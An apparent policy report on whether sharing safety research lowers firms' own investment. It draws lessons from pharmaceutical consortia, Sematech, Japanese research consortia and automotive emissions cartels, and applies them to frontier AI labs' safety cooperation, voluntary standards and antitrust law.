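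The model learned from 2.6 billion measurements of more than 21 million compounds. It predicted how compounds would behave in laboratory tests, which matters for finding effective drugs as well as safe ones. All ten companies got slightly better predictions. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the gap to a perfect score shrank by 4% for one type of prediction and 2% for another. With a 4% improvement, a company whose own model scored 0.70 out of 1 would reach about 0.71. The range of compounds for which the models could give useful predictions grew more, by a median of 12%.

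With gains this small, the shared model could hardly replace a company's own experiments. MELLODDY probably gave its members little reason to cut their research, but it also did little to make their drugs safer. The gains were small partly because companies run their experiments differently, and federated learning doesn't make the results comparable. AI labs would have the same difficulty if each defined deception differently.

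Newer projects are still working out the terms of exchange. According to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab and, in return, trains the models on their data. Requiring data in return makes it harder for a company to take without giving, as most members of Luxembourg's cyber-threat platform did.

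### Public money that firms have to match

The EU supported eTOX and eTRANSAFE through the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a partnership with the European drug industry. The EU paid for the work of universities, small companies and other partners. Large drug companies had to contribute at least as much as the EU and generally couldn't receive EU money. They committed €1 billion to IMI's first programme and €1.425 billion to its second, according to *Industries contribution to IMI projects* by EFPIA, the industry's federation. IHI's *Lifting the lid on in-kind contributions* reports that about 90% of the industry's share comes in kind, mostly as staff time, equipment and materials.

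A matching rule increases a company's own investment only if the company wouldn't have spent the money otherwise. Research Professional News (2016) reported on an evaluation of nine completed projects, which found that industry had put in €1.64 for every euro from the EU. But that figure doesn't show how much of the money companies would have spent anyway.

Suppose a company already planned to spend €5 million on toxicologists and assigns €3 million worth of their time to an IMI project. The project's records show a €3 million contribution, although the company spends no more than it had planned. If the company hired new toxicologists for the project instead, the records would show the same contribution.

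*Review appraises Innovative Medicines Initiative* reports that another review found too little data to show that IMI would keep European drug companies at the forefront of innovation. That review accepted that the programme may have made the industry more resilient during the global financial crisis. If it kept companies from cutting research in those years, some of their contributions were additional. *More private than public* (2020), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of the industry, complains of "a litany of problems" with in-kind funding.

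A government that matched AI labs' contributions to a safety pool would face the same difficulty. The difficulty could be worse if labs contributed computing power, because a lab that contributes time on its own chips can argue for a high price. The government could limit its match to what a lab spends above its previous level, but it would first have to know that level.

### When a rival's drug fails

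Companies often test different drugs that work in the same way. If one drug fails, a company testing another has to decide whether to carry on. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects, each testing one drug for one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger compared projects where a rival had just failed with projects of the same age, for the same kind of disease, where no rival had just failed.

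| Rival drug that failed | Change in the chance that a firm abandons its own project within six months |
|---|---|
| Same disease, works the same way | up 109% |
| Different disease, works the same way | up 17% |
| Same disease, works a different way | no significant change |

Firms abandoned an average of 1.2% of projects per quarter, so the largest of these effects would raise that to about 2.5%. For example, after Incyte's cancer drug epacadostat failed in 2018, NewLink Genetics stopped a trial of a similar drug because of the news, and Bristol-Myers closed three of its own trials.

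Krieger found very similar effects among younger projects, which were unlikely to have finished their own trials. This makes it less likely that similar drugs were just failing independently at about the same time. Firms also stopped responding to rivals' failures once they knew enough themselves. When a drug had reached phase III, the final stage of trials, a rival's failure in phase II made no detectable difference.

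Krieger estimates that without this learning, firms would have run phase II trials for another 1,683 project-quarters (3.7% more), and that learning redirected more than \$2 billion of research spending. The calculation is rough and doesn't show whether firms were right to stop their trials.

Most of this reduction looks like less duplication rather than free-riding. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the firm would have done if it had made the discovery itself. If its own trial had shown that an approach didn't work, it would probably have stopped too, so the rival's failure only saved it the cost of finding out.

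Learning from rivals' failures may also encourage firms to try more. Krieger found that when a project had many rivals using the same technology, the firm was 24% more likely to abandon it at any given time. He suggests that firms start riskier projects when they expect rivals' results to help them decide when to stop. A lab might likewise take on a doubtful line of safety research if it knew other labs would promptly share their failures.

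### Waiting for a rival's results

Krieger assumed that firms don't slow their own trials in the hope of learning from someone else's. Later evidence suggests that some do. In 2017, a new American rule required companies to publish the results of many more trials, including those of drugs that regulators never approved. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) compared trials before and after the rule.

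| | Before 2017 | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase II trials with results reported within two years of completion | 68% | 78% |
| Unsuccessful phase II trials reported within two years | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a phase II trial | about 700 days | about 900 days |
| Phase I trials followed by another trial within a year | nearly 70% | below 50% |
| Active sites in cancer trials after two years | about 8 | fewer than 4 |

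Sites are the hospitals and clinics where a trial recruits and treats patients, so a company can slow a trial by using fewer sites.

A firm can gain a lot by waiting for a rival's trial results. Suppose a trial costs \$50 million and has a 30% chance of producing a drug worth \$200 million. Starting now is worth \$10 million on average. Suppose also that a rival is already testing a similar drug, whose success would raise the firm's chance to 65% and whose failure would lower it to 15%. If the firm waits and runs its trial only if the rival succeeds, its expected gain is \$24 million, less whatever it loses from the delay. But two firms that have not yet started can both make this calculation, and if each expects the other to go first, both trials may start late.

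A firm that waits is relying on somebody else to run the first experiment, even though it hasn't learned that its own trial is pointless. This is closer to a reduction in effort, and patients may wait longer for a drug that works. Cunningham and colleagues show that complete disclosure can therefore be worse for society than partial disclosure.

The before-and-after comparison is weak evidence on its own, because trials could have slowed down for other reasons, such as rising costs. The pandemic doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, since the pattern was much the same when the researchers excluded data after March 2020. Their strongest evidence is that firms cut back more when many related trials had finished but not yet reported, and that this happened only after the rule took effect. But a ten-point rise in reporting seems small relative to the slowdown, so something else probably contributed.

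Firms also respond to rivals' successes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a firm was more likely to start its own phase II trial when more drugs that worked in the same way had succeeded, and less likely when more had failed. A shared finding's effect on other firms' investment can therefore depend on whether it raises or lowers the expected chance that further work will succeed.

Studies of other disclosure rules also find both benefits and costs. Hsu, Lee and colleagues found that an earlier American reporting law improved the quality of new drugs but led firms to suspend more projects, including some that could have saved lives. Wang (2024) found that firms gained most from published failures in fields where they had little expertise, which suggests that these results take less absorptive capacity to use than most research does. Firms that stood to lose an advantage over their rivals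 started fewer trials.

All these rules require companies to publish results about products that may compete. A consortium that shares kidney tests and old toxicity studies gives its members much less reason to wait for one another's results, because these don't reveal whether a rival's current drug works. In an AI pool, the danger that labs wait for one another would probably be greatest if they announced their research plans long before they had results. Announcing plans helps labs avoid duplicate projects, but it also lets each lab see which problems it can leave to others.

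### A legal minimum and a patent

Drug companies can't stop testing in response to a shared safety test, because the law requires a minimum amount of testing. Before a company can test a new drug on people in the United States, it has to give the FDA toxicity data from animal studies. A rival's reassuring results for a different compound don't remove that requirement.

In Gordon and colleagues' two-filter example, full sharing led each firm to cut its spending from 9 to 3.6, while its chance of a breach fell from 10% to 4.6%. If the law required each firm to spend at least 8, both would spend 8, and the risk would fall to 1.2%. Nearly all the shared knowledge would then add to the firms' own work instead of replacing it.

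A legal minimum for safety testing protects only the work the law requires. No regulator made Merck and Novartis look for better kidney markers, and a drug company could leave that kind of research to others while still running every compulsory test. The minimum can also be too low, especially if companies help set it. Prescrire summarises a report in which two campaign groups accused the drug industry of using the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) to lobby regulators and shape rules in its favour.

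Frontier labs have no list of tests that a model must pass before release as settled as the one for drugs. If a lab cut its own testing after receiving a rival's test suite, the law might do little to stop it. A regulator could change this by requiring labs to run agreed tests on every new model. Labs would then have a reason to develop and check those tests together, as drug companies do. Each lab would still have to run the tests itself, as each drug company has to test its own compounds.

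Another difference is that a patent protects a drug company's compound, so the company can explain how it detected kidney damage without letting rivals sell the drug. AI labs rely more on secrecy to protect their models, so a detailed account of how a lab made a model safer might also help a competitor build a better one.

Patents also make waiting expensive for drug companies, because a delayed trial uses up some of the patent's limited term. A company that waits for a rival's results has to hold back its own product. An AI lab can release a model while it waits for a rival to solve a safety problem, so it gives up much less by leaving the work to others, unless the law or a binding commitment prevents it from releasing the model without a solution.

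## Evidence from industrial research consortia

Economists have measured how much members of some industrial research consortia spent on their own research. Nobody seems to have done this for cybersecurity centres or drug-safety consortia. The members' research mostly aimed at better or cheaper products, not safer ones. Members of an American chip consortium appear to have spent less than they otherwise would have, while firms in Japanese consortia usually spent more. No such figures exist for two groups of carmakers that cooperated on cleaner engines, but their cases show how sharing can turn into an agreement not to compete.

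### What Sematech's members spent

In 1987, fourteen American chip makers that were losing ground to Japanese competitors set up Sematech, a consortium to improve how they made chips. It had about $200 million a year, just under half of it from the US Defense Department. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and could do as much research of its own as it liked.

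Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared 71 American firms, six of them Sematech members, between 1970 and 1993. They measured research spending, including Sematech dues, as a share of sales. The members' average rose from 10.5% before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but the other firms' average rose from 7.4% to 11.3%.

New firms that did a lot of research could explain part of that difference, so the study controlled for lasting differences between firms, their age, their spending the year before and changes that affected the whole industry. It estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales.

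A fall in research spending of 1.4% of sales is about $300 million a year for the six members, or 9% of the industry's research. Because this spending includes dues, the members must have cut their in-house research by more than $300 million. Six firms could pay at most $90 million in dues, so the cut was no more than about $390 million.

### Less duplication or free-riding

Irwin and Klenow considered two ways Sematech might change its members' research spending. It could commit members to fund useful research that each would otherwise have left to the others, which would raise their spending by at most the 1% of sales they paid in dues. Or it could do research once that members had each been doing separately, which would lower their spending.

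Suppose each of the 14 members sells $1 billion of chips and pays $10 million in dues. If the government matches the dues, Sematech has $280 million to spend. Even if a dollar of this research were only 8.6% as useful to a member as a dollar of its own, the member could cut $24 million of in-house work and learn as much as before. After dues, its research spending would fall by $14 million, or 1.4% of sales, about the drop the study found.

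In that example, members save money without learning any less, so the cut isn't free-riding. Irwin and Klenow favour this explanation. The dues also stopped members from getting Sematech's results for free. But they protected only Sematech's budget, so a member could still cut its own research too far. Spending figures alone can't show whether that happened, because they don't measure what the firms discovered.

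The other evidence is thin. Members became more profitable relative to other firms, as they would if they had saved money on research, but their productivity varied too much to show any effect. The researchers also asked all 14 members how Sematech had affected their total research spending. Of the five that replied, three said it had made no difference and two said it had let them spend less by making research more efficient.

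Flamm and Wang found errors when they reanalysed the data in *SEMATECH Revisited*. They recalculated one published estimate, a fall of 1.04% of sales, and got 0.01%. Twelve of the 71 firms weren't directly involved in making chips. When Flamm and Wang gave larger firms more weight, they still found a fall in members' spending, even after adding 46 firms and five more years of data. But a method that avoids a known bias in this kind of data mostly gave results too imprecise to rule out no effect. Sematech probably reduced its members' research, but the $300 million figure is much less certain than it looks.

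Flamm and Wang also point out that sharing can make new research worthwhile. Suppose two firms each have a project that would cost $20 million and earn $40 million, but both must first do the same $30 million of preliminary work. Alone, each firm would spend $50 million to earn $40 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million in total and makes a $5 million profit. Their combined research spending rises from zero to $70 million, even though they duplicate none of the preliminary work.

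### Japanese consortia

The Japanese government sponsored at least 237 research consortia between 1959 and 1992. In *Japanese Research Consortia*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998) found that participating firms often spent more on research and got more out of it. Each additional consortium raised a firm's total research spending by about 2%. Sakakibara reports in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* that each one also raised the number of patents a firm obtained for the same research spending by 4% to 8%.

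The effect of joining a consortium on a firm's spending depended on who the other members were. Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, followed 155 firms for up to six years before and after they joined their first consortium, and compared them with 112 firms from the same industries that hadn't joined one.

| Members of the consortium | Estimated effect on a firm's total research spending |
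|---|---|
| All from one industry | down 34% |
| Average mix of industries | up 13% |
| Most varied mix of industries | up 38% |

The average includes a small reduction linked to government subsidies, which the other two rows leave out. Without subsidies, the positive and negative effects roughly cancel out when members are split evenly between two industries.

These effects seem too large to come from a single consortium, because they are changes in a firm's total research spending. Some firms may have already been expanding their laboratories when they joined. Sakakibara suggests that a firm's first consortium has the greatest effect, but the 2% estimate is easier to believe.

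The difference between mixed and single-industry consortia is more informative than the size of either effect. *The Diversity of R&D Consortia and Firm Behavior* (Sakakibara, 2001) also found that members of more varied consortia spent more. When Sakakibara measured variety by firms' patents instead of their industries, members of mixed groups still spent more, but the fall in spending among similar firms was no longer statistically significant.

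Firms from different industries have more to learn from one another, but they often need to do their own research to learn it. Japanese members customarily set up in-house groups to absorb a consortium's results, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity would predict. Firms from different industries are also less likely to compete for the same customers, so they lose less by helping one another. In an earlier survey by Sakakibara, firms estimated that they spent 38% more on research in a consortium's field than they would have without the consortium. Some of that money may have come from their other research.

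### What made the consortia productive

More spending doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara looked at patents in the technologies that about 145 Japanese consortia were trying to develop. Members obtained more of these patents than similar firms outside the consortia, but only about 5% more in the strictest comparison.

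Consortia did better when their members already patented in similar fields, which the study treats as a sign that knowledge could spread easily among them. They also did better when they worked on basic research. They tended to do worse when members sold competing products, but this effect disappeared in the most demanding tests. A consortium's budget seemed to matter much less than who its members were and what they worked on.

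Firms with similar expertise got more out of a consortium, while firms from different industries put more of their own money into research. Frontier labs build similar models, so they could probably use one another's safety findings fairly easily, but they may also be able to drop more of their own work. A pool could then produce useful findings even while its members' own safety investment fell.

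The patent records also suggest that firms held discoveries back. Many consortia owned the patents from joint work, rather than their members. Members' lead over other firms in patenting shrank as the typical consortium was ending, then grew again afterwards. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms waited so they could patent discoveries in their own names. When firms thought a technology had commercial promise, they often ran a parallel project in-house. Nobody could measure spending on these projects, but they show that joint research can lead a firm to do more research of its own.

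### Why Sematech differed

Sakakibara attributes the different results to the kinds of firms involved. Sematech's members all made chips and needed similar equipment and methods, so a shared laboratory could replace much of the work they did separately. The average Japanese consortium brought together firms from several industries, so it had less duplicate work to eliminate.

Japanese firms also had fewer ways to learn from one another outside consortia. Large companies tended to keep researchers for life, and few researchers moved to a competitor. American researchers changed jobs more often and exchanged more information informally, so their employers may have gained less new knowledge by joining a consortium. Frontier labs are closer to the American firms in this respect, because their staff move between competitors and many publish their work.

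Part of the difference may come from how the studies measured spending. Irwin and Klenow divided research spending by sales. If Sematech helped its members sell more chips, that ratio could fall without anyone cutting research. The Japanese studies measured research spending itself and accounted for sales separately.

### The American smog case

In both countries, the consortia left members free to do extra research. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had given up that freedom by conspiring since 1953 to stop competing over equipment that reduced air pollution.

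Under a 1955 agreement, the companies could use one another's patents on pollution controls without paying royalties. This could spread a good device quickly, but the company that invented it would gain little over its rivals.

The government also alleged that the companies had agreed to introduce new equipment only on dates they all accepted. One device sent polluting gases from the crankcase back into the engine to be burned. According to the complaint, the companies could have fitted it to cars nationwide for the 1962 model year, and some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963.

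The complaint also alleged that the carmakers agreed to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964, California approved devices from four outside manufacturers, and the carmakers then found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

The companies settled the case in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so the government never had to prove the conspiracy in court. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls, restricted their exchange of confidential information about those controls, and required them to license the patents covered by their agreement to others without royalties. Nobody knows how much more each company would have spent on cleaner engines if it had worked alone, but the outside manufacturers' success suggests that the carmakers could have moved faster.

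### The European diesel case

In a similar case in Europe, the companies admitted what they had done. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. Their cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue could clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but it required a larger tank or more frequent refills.

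In July 2021, the European Commission found that the companies had colluded between 2009 and 2014. They had agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and had reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. They had also exchanged commercially sensitive information about these features. Each company therefore knew that the others wouldn't compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they all had the technology to do so.

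Volkswagen paid a fine of about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their part and settled. The Commission treated the agreement as illegal in itself, so it didn't have to prove how much pollution the agreement caused or how much research it prevented. The case was separate from Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

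The Commission told the companies that some of their cooperation was lawful, including agreeing on a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks, setting quality standards for the liquid and jointly developing software to control the dose. This cooperation made the technology easier to use without limiting how well any company's cars cleaned their exhaust. AI labs could likewise share a test for dangerous behaviour and still compete to do well on it. But if they agreed not to exceed a certain score, they would remove a reason to invest in safety.

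### Whether research ventures help firms collude

The car cases could be rare exceptions, since most cartels try to stay hidden. In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Sovinsky used a change in American antitrust policy to look for indirect evidence of collusion. From 1993, the first company to confess to a cartel could automatically avoid prosecution if the government hadn't yet started to investigate. This made it riskier to trust a fellow conspirator, but it didn't change the scientific benefits of joint research. If firms joined research ventures only for those benefits, the new policy shouldn't have affected their decisions to join.

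Sovinsky found that the policy reduced the average probability of joining a venture by 41% among computer and chip manufacturers, 34% among telecommunications firms and 33% among oil refiners. The estimates vary with how Sovinsky defined each firm's market, from 21% to 90% for the computer and chip firms. They suggest that some ventures helped firms collude, but they don't show which ones did or whether the firms colluded over research.

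Market shares provide another test, because a venture that makes its members more efficient should help them win sales from other firms, while members that collude to keep prices high should lose sales to firms outside the venture. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (*Collusion through Joint R&D*, 2010) found that firms gained market share and spent more on research when they joined ventures with companies that weren't their competitors. Firms in ventures with direct competitors tended to lose market share, most clearly when their ventures linked them to a large part of the industry. Duso et al. estimate that the danger of collusion begins when these links cover about 18% of a firm's direct competitors.

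A pool of three leading AI labs would probably be well above that level. But the same test might not reveal collusion among them, because it works only if enough firms outside the group can pick up the lost sales. Both studies are also mainly about collusion over prices and output. Labs could keep competing on price while agreeing to limit their safety work, as the German carmakers did with exhaust cleaning.

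### Learning from rivals and competing with them

Another firm's research can help a company by giving it ideas and hurt it by improving a competing product. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated these effects using data on 715 American firms from 1981 to 2001. They used patents to judge which firms worked on similar technology, and sales to judge which firms competed for customers. IBM, for example, worked on technology similar to Intel's but sold mostly different products, while Apple was close to IBM in both technology and products.

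A company's market value, patents and productivity all tended to rise when firms working on similar technology did more research, but its market value fell when its product rivals did more. To check that research was the cause, economists used changes in tax credits that made research cheaper for some firms than for others. They estimated that research earned society a return of about 55%, compared with 21% for the firm that paid for it. Firms therefore did much less research than would have been best for society, even though some of that research only took customers from competitors.

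They also found some evidence, weaker than their main results, that firms spend more on research when their product rivals do. Competition can therefore push firms to invest even as it makes them less willing to share. Both effects are likely for AI safety work that customers notice.

### Where spending rose and where it fell

Firms in the Japanese consortia spent more on their own research when other members brought unfamiliar knowledge and sold different products. They needed researchers of their own to apply what they learned, and the consortium's results gave them new research to pursue. Firms spent less when all the members came from the same industry. Sematech's members probably also spent less, because a shared laboratory could do work that each firm had been paying for separately.

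Frontier labs look more like Sematech's members, because they build similar systems for many of the same customers. But the effect of pooling on labs' own safety investment could differ between projects in the same pool. Three labs writing tests for the same dangerous behaviour may each need fewer people once they share the work. But if one lab specialises in reading models' internal activity and another in controlling AI agents, each may need to hire people who can use the other's findings.

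The car cases add a separate condition that each member must still be free to do more than the others and benefit from it. A minimum requirement for safety testing leaves each lab that freedom, but an agreement to introduce a new safeguard on the same date holds back whichever lab could have introduced it first.

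## What frontier labs share now and what is known of their safety effort

Frontier labs already pool some of their safety findings, but no public data show whether this has changed how much any of them invests in safety. The labs don't publish comparable figures for safety staff, money or computing power, and they keep most of their private exchanges secret. The table shows their sharing arrangements as of early December 2026.

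| Arrangement | Shares findings | Sets a joint budget | Sets minimum standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research and tools | Yes, with everyone | No | No |
| AI Safety Fund (late 2023) | Yes, through outside researchers | Yes, $12 million in total | No |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (March 2025) | Yes, among six companies | No | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models (August 2025) | Yes | No | No |
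| White House accord (September 2026) | Perhaps, at regular meetings | No | Yes, voluntary ones |
| Planned standards body (expected by early 2027) | Perhaps, through incident reports | No known plan | Yes |

### Findings and money that labs pool

Published research reaches every lab, including those that no rival would invite into a private pool. Any lab can use Petri or read about Google DeepMind's probes. But a lab can't publish a working jailbreak without also giving it to attackers.

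Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI can exchange safety findings privately under a Frontier Model Forum agreement. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the exchange is voluntary and covers risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports.

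By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, questions whose answers could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It planned a trial open to other frontier AI companies.

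The Forum reports that the exchange has helped members make their models safer, but it doesn't say how many findings they shared or who supplied them. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, says the details of how members use the agreement are unclear. Outsiders can't count each lab's contributions the way researchers counted contributions to Luxembourg's cyber-threat platform. The Forum's director has told Congress that the usefulness of information matters more than its volume (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

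The agreement probably has little effect on most members' safety research because it covers so little of that research. Its categories include jailbreaks but not general methods for detecting deception or interpreting a model's internal activity, which, if shared, could replace much more of another lab's work.

The AI Safety Fund is the closest the labs have come to a joint budget. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support it together with several philanthropic donors, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). It funds outside researchers, with $4 million for 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million for 11 in its second, in November 2025. One group, SecureBio, developed a 322-question test on solving problems in virus research, which labs can use to check whether a model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work.

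A lab that would have built its own virology test can now spend less, but the saving is small. If the four companies had paid for the whole fund in equal shares, each would have contributed $3 million over about two years. The Forum's own income was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, while Sematech had about $200 million a year. The fund can pay for tests that no single lab would have commissioned, but it is far too small to show what labs would do if they planned most of their safety research together.

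In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that they focused on models already available to the public, perhaps because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators. Each lab put effort into testing a competitor's product, and the competitor learned from the results. A rival's tests may find faults that a lab's own tests miss, which gives the lab more to fix and a reason to invest more. But a lab that came to rely on its rival to find faults might cut its own testing.

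### Minimum standards agreed in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026 calling for slower development, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies had been working together for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

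Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The labs haven't said how it would enforce these standards. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

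A Chinese account of The Information's reporting gives more detail (李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The working group hadn't decided whether the new body should test models itself. It didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open-source models in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry worried the body would shut out competitors. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted it would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding another organisation.

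On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Forum as well, while xAI and the chip maker Nvidia don't. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
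- an independent outside auditor;
- a board committee that oversees the work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

The accord isn't legally binding. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also had detailed requirements and little punishment for breaking them, and its members improved no faster than other firms. The White House has since applied some pressure through its SI Force ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the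 administration's new term for AI), which gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The accord and the planned body could both affect a lab's safety budget, though neither would set it. Suppose a lab needs 50 people on monitoring and internal checks to pass an audit. A lab with 30 has to find another 20. If it hires them, its safety investment rises, but if it moves them from safety research, the total stays the same. A lab that already has 80 could cut 30 and still pass.

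Congress may turn voluntary standards into legal ones. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, the draft SAFE AI Act, would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and the labs would have released several more generations of models by then.

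### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law leaves considerable room for safety cooperation. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. It also limits the damages that partners would pay if they lost a case to the actual harm, instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, because the Act covers prototype testing and the exchange of research information.

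The Act doesn't cover agreements that restrict output. If labs agreed to stop developing a dangerous type of model until they had made it safe, a court could see the pause as an illegal limit on production. A jointly funded safety laboratory would be much easier to defend. An agreement to cap each lab's safety work would be much harder to defend, since it would resemble the German carmakers' agreement on exhaust cleaning.

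Labs may avoid lawful cooperation if they can't tell where the limits are. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew guidelines describing "safety zones" for cooperation between competitors. Felstead suggests issuing new guidelines that cover AI safety research. He also proposes that Congress allow pauses tied to specific dangers, or copy the antitrust exemption that companies already have for sharing information about cyber threats. Meanwhile, labs can ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before they go ahead.

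Anthropic has asked for clearer rules, and Amodei sought a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for one. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Someone familiar with the proposal said in September that it had become part of the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would protect the exchange of information but not joint safety budgets or a coordinated pause.

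Critics suspect that companies could use safety as a cover for collusion. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

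Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption for rival firms that agree safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, but they saw value in official guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that a Supreme Court decision may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

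These disputes are mostly about labs slowing down together, which is legally much riskier than sharing findings or funding research. Labs have a legal way to fund research jointly as well as to share findings, so the law probably isn't the only reason their joint safety budget is so small.

### Research that labs keep back

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers said the company was particularly cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished.

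Labs have some good reasons not to publish all their safety work. Writing a paper takes time that researchers could spend on the next problem, and a small improvement may not justify it. Some findings are also dangerous to publish. For tests of whether models could help with biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum has suggested that labs publish some results, show others only to trusted experts and keep the rest private.

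Commercial motives are a bigger problem for a pool, because a lab that won't publish a finding for fear of helping competitors has the same reason not to give it to them directly. Sandhaus and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that self-driving car companies held back crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. A private pool can still help with findings that labs withhold only because they are embarrassing.

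Labs may invest more in safety when they keep findings from one another, as they do in Gordon and colleagues' model. Complaints about unpublished research therefore suggest that labs could be safer for the same money, but not that they are spending too little.

### How much each lab invests

Safety staff numbers are hard to compare across labs because labs have no common definition of safety staff. Resignations give a rough idea of a lab's priorities. When Jan Leike left as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". He was well placed to know, but his complaint describes one company before the Forum's agreement existed.

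Labs are no clearer about how much computing power they use for safety. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% is the best-known figure, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much its safety researchers actually used. No other frontier lab seems to publish a regular figure either.

A lab's safety papers are easy to count, but the count omits unpublished work and gives major and minor discoveries equal weight. It would be especially misleading after pooling began. If a lab stopped publishing its work on jailbreaks and shared it with the Forum instead, it would appear to be doing less safety research even if it was doing as much as before.

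Company filings are more trustworthy than press releases, because companies can face penalties for misleading investors. But American accounting rules only require companies to report total research and development spending, not safety spending separately. Google DeepMind's spending is also included in the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) independently rates nine companies on the same 37 indicators in six areas. The table includes two of those areas, including existential safety, which covers how well companies are preparing for extreme risks from future AI.

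| Company | Forum member | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | D+ | F |
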